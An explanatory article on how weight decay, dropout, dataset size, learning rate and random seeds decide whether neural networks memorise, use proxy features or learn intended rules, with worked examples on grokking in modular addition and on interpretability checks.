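# How weight decay, dropout, data size and learning rate affect which solution a neural network learns

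## Several solutions to one training set, and the settings that choose between them

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training runs the network on examples with known answers and changes the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Modern networks usually have far more weights than the examples can determine, so many different sets of weights give the right answers on the training data, and some of them behave quite differently on other inputs. Which set training finds depends partly on settings that engineers often pick for convenience or for a good average score: how fast the weights shrink (weight decay), whether parts of the network switch off at random (dropout), how large each change to the weights is (the learning rate), how many examples there are, and, when developers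 train a finished language model further, any penalty for moving away from that model.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When location no longer went with shape, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes. The network could also have told the training pictures apart by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

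A fitting solution here means a set of learned weights, together with the procedure they carry out, that gets the training data right. The intended solution is the fitting solution that keeps doing what the designer wanted on new inputs, which in the star and moon example means judging by shape. A proxy solution is a fitting solution that relies on a feature that merely coincides with the intended one in training, such as location. When the network is an agent that acts competently towards such a stand-in for its intended goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The intention is the designer's alone, since nothing in the star and moon pictures marks shape as the target.

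### Three different contests

Experiments have set up at least three kinds of competition between solutions, and results from one kind may not hold for another.

In the simplest case, a network can either memorise the training examples or learn a general rule. Memorising means storing the answer to each example separately, which gives perfect accuracy on the training set and poor accuracy on new examples of the same kind. A held-out test set drawn at random from the same source as the training data is enough to detect this.

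A held-out test cannot show which of two general rules a network has learned if both rules fit the data. Rules based on shape and on location both pass it, and so do "equal numbers of opening and closing brackets" and "properly nested brackets" on the strings that *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used for training. A setting that discourages memorisation has no obvious effect on which of these rules the network learns, since neither rule depends on memorisation.

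In the remaining case, a shortcut that is nearly always right competes with a core feature that is always right. Suppose most photographs of cows show grass, but a few show a beach. Grass is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label only in training, and the animal is the core feature, which still predicts it afterwards. The beach photographs are conflicting examples, where the shortcut points to the wrong label. "Grass means cow" does not fit the training data by itself, but a large network can reach zero training error by using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions. A setting that discourages memorising therefore acts on only one part of this proxy solution.

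Sometimes the intended rule is not among the best-fitting solutions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that is missing from the image of the skin, so a model that ignores it could score worse even on held-out data. Choosing a different solution from among those that fit best cannot fix this kind of failure, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural.

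### The settings and their update rules

Write θ for all the weights together and f(θ) for the loss on the current batch of training examples. The gradient ∇f(θ) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws each batch at random, takes the step

θ ← θ − α∇f(θ)

where α is the learning rate. Everything else in this section modifies that line or the data behind it.

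Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, with strength λ. Engineers do this in two ways. Coupled L2 adds a penalty to the loss, making it f(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖². Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and its square root, ‖θ‖, is the weight norm. The penalty's gradient is λθ, so the step becomes

θ ← θ − α∇f(θ) − αλθ.

Decoupled decay leaves the loss alone and shrinks the weights separately. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write it as

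θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ).

Under plain SGD the two are the same procedure, provided the L2 coefficient equals the decay rate divided by α.

If a weight is 2.0, with α = 0.1 and a coupled λ of 0.01, decay subtracts 0.1 × 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.002 from it in one step. If the gradient is −0.03, so that raising the weight would lower the loss, the gradient step adds 0.003 and the weight rises to 2.001. Later in training, when the network fits better and the gradient has weakened to −0.01, the gradient step adds only 0.001, and a weight of 2.0 falls to 1.999. The gradient step and the decay cancel when the gradient is −0.02. A weight that no longer helps has a gradient of zero, so it loses a thousandth of its size at each step and half of it in about 693 steps. λ therefore sets how much a weight must contribute to the fit to keep its size.

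The equivalence fails with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's typical gradient. (*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that it already fails when SGD uses momentum, an average over past gradients.) The coupled penalty is part of the gradient, so Adam divides it too. For example, with α = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, consider two weights of 2.0, the first with typical gradients around 1 and the second around 0.1. Coupled L2 shrinks the first by roughly 0.00002 per step and the second by roughly 0.0002, ten times as much, even though the weights are the same size. AdamW keeps the decay out of the division and shrinks both by 0.00002. On image classification, Loshchilov and Hutter measured test errors about 15% lower, in relative terms, with the decoupled form.

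Values of λ from different experiments are hard to compare for this reason, and also because its definition varies. The formula in Loshchilov and Hutter's paper leaves the learning rate out of the decay, while PyTorch, a widely used software library, multiplies λ by the learning rate (*Source code for torch.optim.adamw*). With PyTorch's defaults of 0.001 for the learning rate and 0.01 for λ, a weight changed only by decay takes about 69,300 steps to halve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as typical for language models, which reduces this to about 6,900 steps at the same learning rate.

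Dropout computes the gradient on a different random part of the network at each training step. It sets each unit's output to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average output the same as at test time, when all units are on. A solution that depends on a single unit therefore produces errors whenever that unit is off.

Dataset size means the number of distinct training examples, not the number of training steps. Li and colleagues, for instance, made five passes over 200,000 distinct strings. Each additional example is another condition a solution must meet to fit the data, but it helps choose between two solutions only if they disagree on it. A million more images of stars in their usual corners would fit a location rule and a shape rule equally well. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about large real datasets, where shortcuts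 persist because the biases that produce them remain.

### Why the training loss leaves the choice open

Even a model with two weights can fit one training set in many ways. Suppose the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and every training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the target 2. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the pair (2, 0) gives 2, (1, 1) gives 1 and (0, 2) gives 0. The training loss and its gradient are zero for all of these pairs, so gradient descent does not move the weights from one pair to another.

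The starting point can determine which solution training finds. The two weights always have the same gradient here, so training changes them equally and the difference between them stays constant. Training from (0, 0) reaches (1, 1), but training from (2, 0) changes nothing because those weights already fit the data. D'Amour and colleagues use the more general result that, in a linear model, gradient descent from zero finds the fitting solution with the smallest weight norm.

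A penalty also breaks the tie. With coupled L2, the difference between the weights shrinks at every step, and training ends near (1, 1) from any starting point (at 0.995 each for λ = 0.01). If the designer meant the model to use x₁ alone, this solution is wrong, and the model relies even more on x₂ when x₂ is larger. If x₂ is 3 in training instead of 1, the smallest weights that fit are (0.2, 0.6), and x₂ contributes 1.8 of the output of 2. Weight decay favours the inputs that produce the most output for the least weight, and whether those are the intended features depends on the task.

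In real networks, the solution also depends on the path of training, including the size of the steps and the order of the batches. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) follow one such path. They trained a network of 200 neurons with weight decay on just four data points. By pass 447 through the data, the network fitted the points, but its curve was well away from the one that had generated them. The weights then kept shrinking until roughly pass 16,000. By pass 80,000, the surviving neurons had gathered into two tight groups, each acting as a single neuron, and the curve closely followed the true one. For nearly all of the training, the network was moving from one solution that fitted the data to another.

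The random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples, also affects which solution a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. They also tested 100 versions of the language model BERT, which scored the similarity of sentences about equally well (0.87 to 0.90 against human ratings), but the correlation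 between their gender associations for occupations and actual US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The random seed may have less effect on which solution a larger model learns. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The models' predictions diverged early in training. They then slowly converged again in the larger models, faster as size increased, but never did in the smaller ones. This agreement is averaged over text, however, so two models can agree closely overall and still differ on the rare inputs where a proxy and the intended rule give different answers.

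### Finding out which solution a network learned

The most direct way to find out which solution a network learned is a separating test, which uses inputs on which two solutions that fit the training set give different answers. A star in a moon's corner is one such input. D'Amour and colleagues describe several forms of this test, such as scoring subgroups of the data separately, or changing one feature of an input and checking whether the answer changes with it. The weakness is that someone has to think of the rival rules beforehand. Moving the stars and moons around catches a network that uses location, but networks that use shape or pixel count both pass, and only a test that also varies size tells them apart. Middling scores can also mislead. Some of Li and colleagues' models scored about 55% on a test meant to distinguish two rules, which looks like confusion, but they were consistently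 following another rule based only on the first symbol.

Separating tests show what a network does. To learn how the network does it, researchers look for the responsible circuit, a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation. In ablation, they set a part's output to zero or some neutral value and measure what the network then does worse. This can overstate the part's role. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities, and the model's margin in favour of the right answer fell by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing, so the chosen neurons looked important. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing. These neurons supplied a nearly constant signal and, as far as the test could show, held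 no information about the particular question.

Ablation can also understate a part's role, because other parts make up for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup components in the language model GPT-2 small. Ranking components by the damage done when each was removed alone identified the backups only slightly better than chance (0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Repeating the ranking with the three main components already removed raised the score to 0.94. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair comes from neurons that oppose the main one all the time, rather than from a reaction to its removal. They found such neurons in four language models, where deleting the main neuron also removes the opposition to it. An ablation's effect may also depend on the test data. When Li and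 colleagues flattened the attention patterns in their models, accuracy on familiar strings dropped by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on the separating test changed substantially. An ablation tested on training-like data can therefore miss the mechanism that matters on new inputs.

Even when an experiment cleanly identifies one mechanism, others may produce the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports small networks in which several different circuits each reproduce the behaviour without error, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs of the same in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. In Yavuz's two-step questions, overwriting a group of 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets, either of which was enough to flip the answer.

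A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of an input, say the shape of an object, from a network's internal activations, the values its units take on that input. Success shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). This is a serious limitation here, because a network that sorts stars from moons by location may still carry plenty of information about shape. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that could be recognising individual words. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels. The difference between the two accuracies shows how much of the result goes beyond the probe's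 own capacity to learn.

A stricter check is to erase the direction in the activations that the probe relies on and see whether the network's answers change. If they do, the network was probably using the information, though erasure can also damage neighbouring information. Barez and colleagues warn that if the answers don't change, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

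## Weight decay: memorising the answers or computing them

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 such questions. In 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of them and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered the training questions correctly but did badly on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other half rose to nearly 100%. They called this grokking. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues reproduced the result in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026).

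Grokking is useful here because a single training run passes through two solutions that fit the training data, first a memorising one and then a general one. Khanh, Hoa and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on the same task from ten random seeds. Nine of the ten runs passed 99% accuracy on the training questions by step 800, but the ten runs took 1,840 steps on average to reach 99% on the held-out questions. The training answers were right throughout the gap, so something other than fitting them was changing the weights.

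### What the two circuits do

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the procedure that a one-layer transformer uses after grokking. It treats numbers as angles, much as a clock face does. For a modulus p, the network picks a few frequencies ω = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number, and proceeds as follows:

1. It converts a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and does the same for b.
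2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of ω(a + b), using identities such as cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) = cos(ω(a + b)).
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies.

These scores are called logits, and the network converts them into probabilities. For the right answer, a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p, so every cosine equals 1. A single frequency could leave a very thin margin. With p = 113 and k = 1, the number next to the right answer scores 0.998. With k = 40 it scores −0.61, so a network that adds several frequencies can separate the right answer clearly from all the others. The calculation doesn't depend on which questions were in the training set, so it also works on questions the network hasn't seen.

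The memorising circuit is much less well understood. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, mention at least two versions of it, one that stores a + b and b + a as the same question and one that stores them separately. They measure its strength by what remains of the network's logits after subtracting the trigonometric part. This measure is rough because both circuits give high scores to the right answers on training questions, so the trigonometric part tends to include some of the memorising circuit's output.

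The network changes internally more gradually than the jump in test accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues describe three stages: memorisation, formation of the generalising trigonometric circuit, and cleanup, in which the remaining memorisation disappears. The generalising circuit strengthens long after training accuracy has reached 100%, while the memorising circuit still produces wrong answers on the held-out questions.

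### Why decay moves weight from one circuit to the other

Varma and colleagues start their account from the loss. Classification networks usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. This loss never quite reaches zero. With two possible answers, it is 0.0067 if the right answer's logit is 5 higher than the other's, and 0.000045 if it is 10 higher. A network that already gets every training question right can therefore still lower its loss by scaling up its logits, which usually means larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and they settle where the two effects balance.

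When a network has two circuits, this balance applies to each of them. A circuit is efficient if it produces a large logit from a small weight norm. The more efficient circuit lowers the loss more per unit of norm, so it settles at a greater strength. The loss depends only on the circuits' combined output, so as the efficient circuit grows, less loss remains for the other to reduce. The gradient that maintains the other circuit's weights then weakens, and weight decay shrinks them.

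Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions together are enough for grokking: one circuit generalises while another fits the training data without generalising, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. They tested this in a small simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one right on all questions and one right only on the training questions. Training could only adjust each table's strength. With all three conditions met, the generalising table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising one. When they made the generalising table less efficient, it never grew. When both tables were equally quick to learn, test loss fell together with training loss. In this model, efficiency determines which table training ends up using, and the difference in learning speed causes the delay before the network generalises. The simulation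 shows only that the conditions are sufficient, and Varma and colleagues warn against treating it as a quantitative model of real networks.

A randomly chosen real run followed a similar course. By step 200, training accuracy was perfect and the weight norm was at its peak. The norm and the training loss then both fell until about step 1,500. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

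### Two circuits with the same output

Suppose a memorising circuit M and a generalising circuit G both raise the logit of the right answer on training questions. At strength 1, each adds 1 to the logit, but G has a weight norm of 1 and M has a weight norm of 2. These are the norms Varma and colleagues used in their simulation. Assume for now that a circuit's norm is proportional to its strength. If G has strength g, M has strength m, and the network needs a total logit of 10, then g + m = 10 and the weight penalty is (λ/2)(g² + 4m²). The loss on the training data is the same however the 10 is divided.

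| Strength of G | Strength of M | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200λ |
| 1 | 9 | 162.5λ |
| 5 | 5 | 62.5λ |
| 8 | 2 | 40λ |
| 10 | 0 | 50λ |

A network that has only memorised has a weight decay penalty of 200λ. Moving strength from M to G lowers the penalty without changing any training answer. The penalty is lowest when G has 8 units of strength and M has 2. M shrinks but doesn't disappear, because its last few units add very little to the penalty.

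The split also explains why test accuracy can jump even while the weights change smoothly. On a held-out question, G supports the right answer and M supports a wrong one, so the network's answer changes from wrong to right when g overtakes m, which happens when both are 5.

Whether M remains depends on how output grows with the weights. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c to the power κ. With two layers, a circuit's squared norm grows only in proportion to its strength, and the penalty becomes (λ/2)(g + 4m). The penalty is now 8λ for the 8 to 2 split and 5λ for G alone, so the memorising circuit should disappear. Varma and colleagues prove the general result that all the strength goes to the most efficient circuit when κ is 2 or more, and is divided among the circuits when κ is smaller.

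### The presence of a penalty and its strength

Every entry in the table is a multiple of λ, so the 8 to 2 split has the lowest penalty whether λ is 0.001 or 1. The splits have equal penalties only when λ = 0. In this model, the same circuit therefore dominates at any positive λ.

The size of λ also affects how quickly the network shifts from M to G. Moving the first unit of strength reduces the penalty by 37.5λ, so the force behind the move is proportional to λ. A stronger penalty also lowers the total logit at which the network settles. At λ = 1, a total logit of 10 would carry a penalty of at least 40, far more than the loss of 4.7 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

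The cancellation assumes that both circuits fit the training data equally well and that their norms grow with output in the same way. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency is hard to define precisely because the second assumption can fail. One circuit might need a smaller norm than the other at high logits but a larger norm at low logits. λ could then affect which circuit the network learns by changing the logit level at which it settles.

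To test the prediction directly, they first trained networks on all 12,769 questions for modulus 113, which gave perfect accuracy, and then continued training on small subsets with several values of λ. When the subset was small enough, the networks went back to memorising, an effect the researchers call ungrokking. This happened at the same subset size for every λ, and the curves of final test accuracy overlapped almost perfectly. The result held on most of their other tasks, but not all. This is good evidence about which solution training ends with, because the networks already contained the generalising circuit and could only keep it or lose it. A network trained from scratch still has to build that circuit before training stops, and the time this takes depends on λ.

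### What happens as λ rises

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, named four possible outcomes of training. In memorisation, only training accuracy becomes high. In grokking, test accuracy also becomes high, but later. In comprehension, both rise at about the same time. In confusion, the network fails to fit the training data. They mapped which outcome a toy model of addition reached at different learning rates and weight decay strengths. The settings that led to generalisation, through either grokking or comprehension, lay between those that led to memorisation and those that led to confusion.

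Khanh and colleagues measured most of this range in their one-layer transformer, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten runs for each λ.

| λ | Runs that generalised | Mean steps to generalise | Squared weight norm on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | none by step 15,000 | 14,808 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none by step 15,000 | 14,686 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 |
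| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | none | none |

The runs in the top two rows would probably have generalised with more training. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the time to generalise is roughly proportional to 1/λ, and extending the fitted line to λ = 0.01 gives about 120,000 steps, eight times the length of those runs. At λ = 0.01, the squared norm had also fallen to 11,877, as one would expect if the shift was under way but slow.

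In the middle rows, the delay depends on how quickly decay can shrink the weights from their memorising size. Each step, decay removes a fixed fraction of every weight, equal to the learning rate times λ in this set-up. The time needed is therefore about 1/(learning rate × λ), multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the squared norms before and after. At λ = 1, decay alone would shrink the squared norm by 0.2% per step. Khanh and colleagues measured 0.14%. With that rate, the formula gives a delay of 1,251 steps, and the actual delay was 1,000. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the same dependence on learning rate and λ for linear models, where the weights can change in some directions without affecting any training prediction, and only decay moves them in those directions. Delays in modular addition followed the same scaling.

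At λ = 2, the networks never built up large weights, and at λ = 5 none generalised. The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. With plain SGD, λ = 1 was already strong enough to shrink the weights towards zero before the network had fitted anything, while networks trained with AdamW generalised in every run.

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found the same general pattern in a larger set of experiments, using the same task, optimiser and learning rate but a four-layer transformer. Few runs generalised below about λ = 0.016. Between 0.1 and 2.0, about 90% to 100% of runs did, and the time they needed fell from 1,090 epochs (passes through the training data) to 83. At λ = 10, all the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input, developed identical patterns and the network failed. The upper limit also depended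 on the network's size. At λ = 1, a network with 0.82 million weights generalised reliably, but one with 85 million collapsed.

Some networks in these experiments generalised but later stopped doing so. Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 epochs. All five runs at λ = 0.1 kept their accuracy, but four of the 15 runs at λ = 0.5 or higher lost it.

The useful range of λ varies widely between set-ups. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), with modulus 31 and the optimiser Adam, every run with decay of up to 0.003 generalised, but at 0.01 the networks could not fit the training set. *NeuralGrok* (2025) also reports failure at 0.01, a value that was too weak to produce grokking in Khanh and colleagues' runs. The difference between coupled and decoupled decay may explain part of this discrepancy. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with only 12,000 weights did best at 0.1, where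 90% of runs generalised, against 20% with no decay and none at 1.0. The outcomes occur in the same order across experiments, but at different values of λ.

### Shrinking the weights after the data fit

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a more general result without reference to circuits. They study gradient descent with a small coupled penalty, in the limit of very small steps, and show that training has two phases. The weights first move almost exactly as they would without decay, until they reach a set of solutions that fit the training data. Then, at times of order 1/λ, they drift along that set in whichever direction reduces the weight norm fastest.

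The simplest example of this drift is the two-weight model from the previous section, where decay moves the weights from (2, 0) to near (1, 1). The difference between the weights shrinks to 37% of its starting value by time 1/λ. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, that takes 1,000 steps, and halving λ doubles the number of steps.

Their main example is filling in a table with missing entries. They built a 20 × 20 table from three underlying patterns, showed the model half of the entries, and allowed it to use up to ten patterns. By time 1, the model fitted the visible entries, but it used more patterns than it needed and predicted the hidden entries poorly. With λ = 0.001, the surplus patterns began to fade around time 100. By time 10,000 only three remained, and they matched the true ones. The drift led to the right table because a small weight norm favours few patterns in this model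 and the true table had few. The same drift would have led away from the true table if that table had needed all ten patterns.

The theorem shows only that the norm falls, not that test performance improves. The drift can also stop at a solution with a smaller norm than its neighbours but not the smallest overall. The proof covers regression, where the weights converge to finite values. In classification with cross-entropy, which is how researchers usually train networks on modular addition, the weights can grow indefinitely if there is no weight decay, so the theorem is only a close analogy there.

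### Starting weights, and composing against memorising

How far the weights have to shrink depends on where they start. When the initial weights are large, a network can fit the training data by changing each of them only slightly. It keeps its initial random features and adjusts how it combines them. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the features change. Lazy solutions often generalise badly, and weight decay can slowly move the network out of them. In 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark combined small datasets, large initial weights and weight decay to produce grokking outside arithmetic, in image classification and text sentiment analysis. Small initial weights avoid the lazy phase, but training starts slowly.

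The 200-neuron network that Xu and colleagues trained with weight decay started from large weights, and its neurons formed groups long after it had fitted the data. Networks that started from small weights and had no decay also formed groups, but without the separate early phase of fitting. In experiments with other target curves, however, the trained networks had more groups than the target needed, so weight decay had made the solution simpler without recovering the structure that generated the data.

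These settings matter more when memorising competes with combining known steps. Xu and colleagues also trained a transformer on inputs containing two instruction symbols that together determine the answer. For example, symbol 3 might mean "add 5" and symbol 4 "subtract 2". They left every example with both 3 and 4, in either order, out of training. A network that has memorised an answer for each pair of symbols has no stored answer for this pair, but one that has learned each instruction separately can apply both. With λ = 0.8, accuracy on the missing pair was substantially higher than with no weight decay.

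*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that small initial weights and stronger weight decay both favour solutions that apply the individual rules over solutions that memorise combinations. The paper also reports benefits on several real-world tasks, but it examines the internal mechanism only in small models with synthetic data.

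The timing of decay may matter as much as its amount. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) found that networks with decay during only a quarter of training reached 93% accuracy on unseen combinations, compared with 91% for decay throughout. With the total amount held constant, decay in the middle of training gave five to nine times the accuracy of decay at the start. Shifting the start of the window by 100 steps could change accuracy from 15%, which was chance level, to 61%. The study also found that very small initial weights made the good solutions harder to reach, contrary to the usual advice. According to Verma, the sensitivity to timing does not appear in modular arithmetic, so it may be specific to composition tasks.

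### Grokking without weight decay

If weight decay causes the shift to the general solution, networks without it should stay with memorisation, and many do. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking at λ = 0, and no sign that the trigonometric circuit had formed. None of the five runs without decay in *Grokking Can Be Steered* generalised within 15,000 epochs. Without decay, networks learning several modular tasks at once also failed to generalise in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), as did a linear classifier trained for a million epochs in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023).

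But some networks generalise without weight decay. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, a fifth of the runs without decay generalised. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network without decay grokked and later lost its ability to generalise, while an otherwise identical one with λ = 0.01 stayed near its peak for a long time. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model in which the delay can occur without decay, though decay can change the length of the delay or prevent the model from ever reaching a given test score. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 case of grokking with squared error and no regularisation, although Boursier and colleagues remark that, as far as they know, regression cannot grok without decay.

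Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent tends weakly towards efficient circuits even without weight decay, and that decay adds to this tendency. This would explain why grokking becomes slower as λ falls but does not always disappear when λ is zero. Kumar and colleagues (2024) instead describe grokking as the change from lazy to rich training. Weight decay can speed up this change, but some networks make it without decay. The two explanations are compatible, since a network leaving the lazy phase may also be moving to a more efficient circuit.

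Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay differently. Once a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering cross-entropy just by scaling up its outputs, without learning anything new. Eventually the outputs grow so large that rounding errors matter. With two possible answers, when the correct one's logit is 17 higher than the other's, the probability calculation involves 1 + e⁻¹⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The loss is then zero, the gradient vanishes and learning stops. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small. Prieto and colleagues also built an optimiser that removes the part of each step that only scales up the outputs, and networks trained with it generalised without the usual delay and without weight decay.

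This seriously challenges the idea that networks generalise because decay selects small weights. It suggests that some networks were already moving towards the general solution and that decay only kept them from stalling. But it does not explain ungrokking. Numerical problems give no reason to expect a network that already generalises to return to memorising when its training set shrinks, whereas the efficiency account predicted that it would. Most likely, decay both selects small weights and prevents stalling, in proportions that vary with the loss function, the optimiser and the numerical precision.

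The weight norm is also an imperfect predictor of which solution a network will learn. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tracked a related quantity, the size of the part of the weights that does not affect the training predictions. Early in training with Adam, this quantity was lower in every run that later generalised than in every run without decay, but no single threshold separated generalising from memorising networks across training methods. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared networks with matched norms and found that a change in their internal representations predicted generalisation better than the norm did.

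Weight decay is also not enough by itself to produce grokking. Tian and colleagues repeated the standard experiment with the same network, λ and number of training questions, but always put a + b and b + a in the same half of the data. Across ten seeds, the networks memorised the training half and accuracy on the other half stayed low. As the researchers divided more of these pairs between the two halves, grokking gradually returned.

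## The amount and variety of training data

Tian and colleagues kept the network, λ and the number of training questions the same, and prevented grokking by changing only which questions were in the training half. The kind of data therefore matters as well as the amount. A network needs larger weights to memorise more examples, but it doesn't need larger weights to use a proxy unless the added examples include cases where the proxy gives the wrong answer or takes larger weights to apply.

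### When memorising costs more than a rule

Suppose that storing the answer to one example, and giving it with some fixed confidence, adds c to a network's weight penalty. A general rule adds C however many examples there are. Memorising n examples adds c × n, which is less than the rule adds when n is below C/c and more when n is above it. If c = 0.05 and C = 50, values chosen only for illustration, the two penalties are equal at 1,000 examples. Memorising 300 examples adds 15, compared with 50 for the rule, and memorising 3,000 adds 150.

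Varma and colleagues, in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call the crossing point the critical dataset size. They argue that when an example is added to the training set, a general circuit almost always answers it correctly already and can stay as it is. A memorising circuit almost always gets it wrong and needs extra weight to fix the answer, so only the memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the data grow.

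To check this on modular addition, they needed networks with only the memorising circuit or only the generalising one. A network can only memorise random answers, so they trained the first group on those. They trained the second group on large datasets and kept the networks that produced over 95% of their output with the trigonometric method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same logit, while the generalising networks needed about the same norm at every size. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

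### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If there is a critical size, a network that has already learned the rule should lose it when the training set shrinks below that size. Varma and colleagues measured this effect, the ungrokking described in the previous section, on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 of the 12,769 questions, with ten seeds each. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the full task collapsed. With 800 to 1,000 questions, or 6% to 8% of the total, some runs ended at about 70% accuracy. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout.

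The subsets contained no new examples, so this differs from the forgetting that often happens when a network learns a new task. The networks still answered every training example correctly, but they replaced a general rule with memorized answers that required smaller weights. Ungrokking also occurred on many of the nine other tasks, with test accuracy often falling to nearly 0%.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network trained from scratch might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues tested this with 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 questions and ten seeds for each. At least six of the 200 runs, including one that finished at 83%, ended with middling test accuracy, a result they call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. One run with 1,532 questions reached 55%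 after about 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100%.

The semi-grokking result is weaker evidence than the ungrokking one, since the theory allows a mixture but doesn't require it, and longer training might have changed many of the outcomes. The threshold also differed between experiments. One run from scratch needed about 2,000 questions to reach 70%, twice as many as the networks that started with the rule. In the ungrokking runs, the final training loss was always lower than in networks trained from scratch on the same questions, so the networks that started from random weights missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the path of training affect which circuits a network finds.

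### Why more of the same data leaves a proxy in place

A proxy rule also has a fixed penalty. Suppose it is 20, while the intended rule's penalty is still 50 and each memorised example still adds 0.05. If the proxy gives the right answer on all the training data, memorising has the lowest penalty below 400 examples, and the proxy has the lowest above that. The intended rule never has the lowest penalty, even with a million examples. Adding data would move the network from memorising to the proxy, and its accuracy on an ordinary held-out test would rise to 100%.

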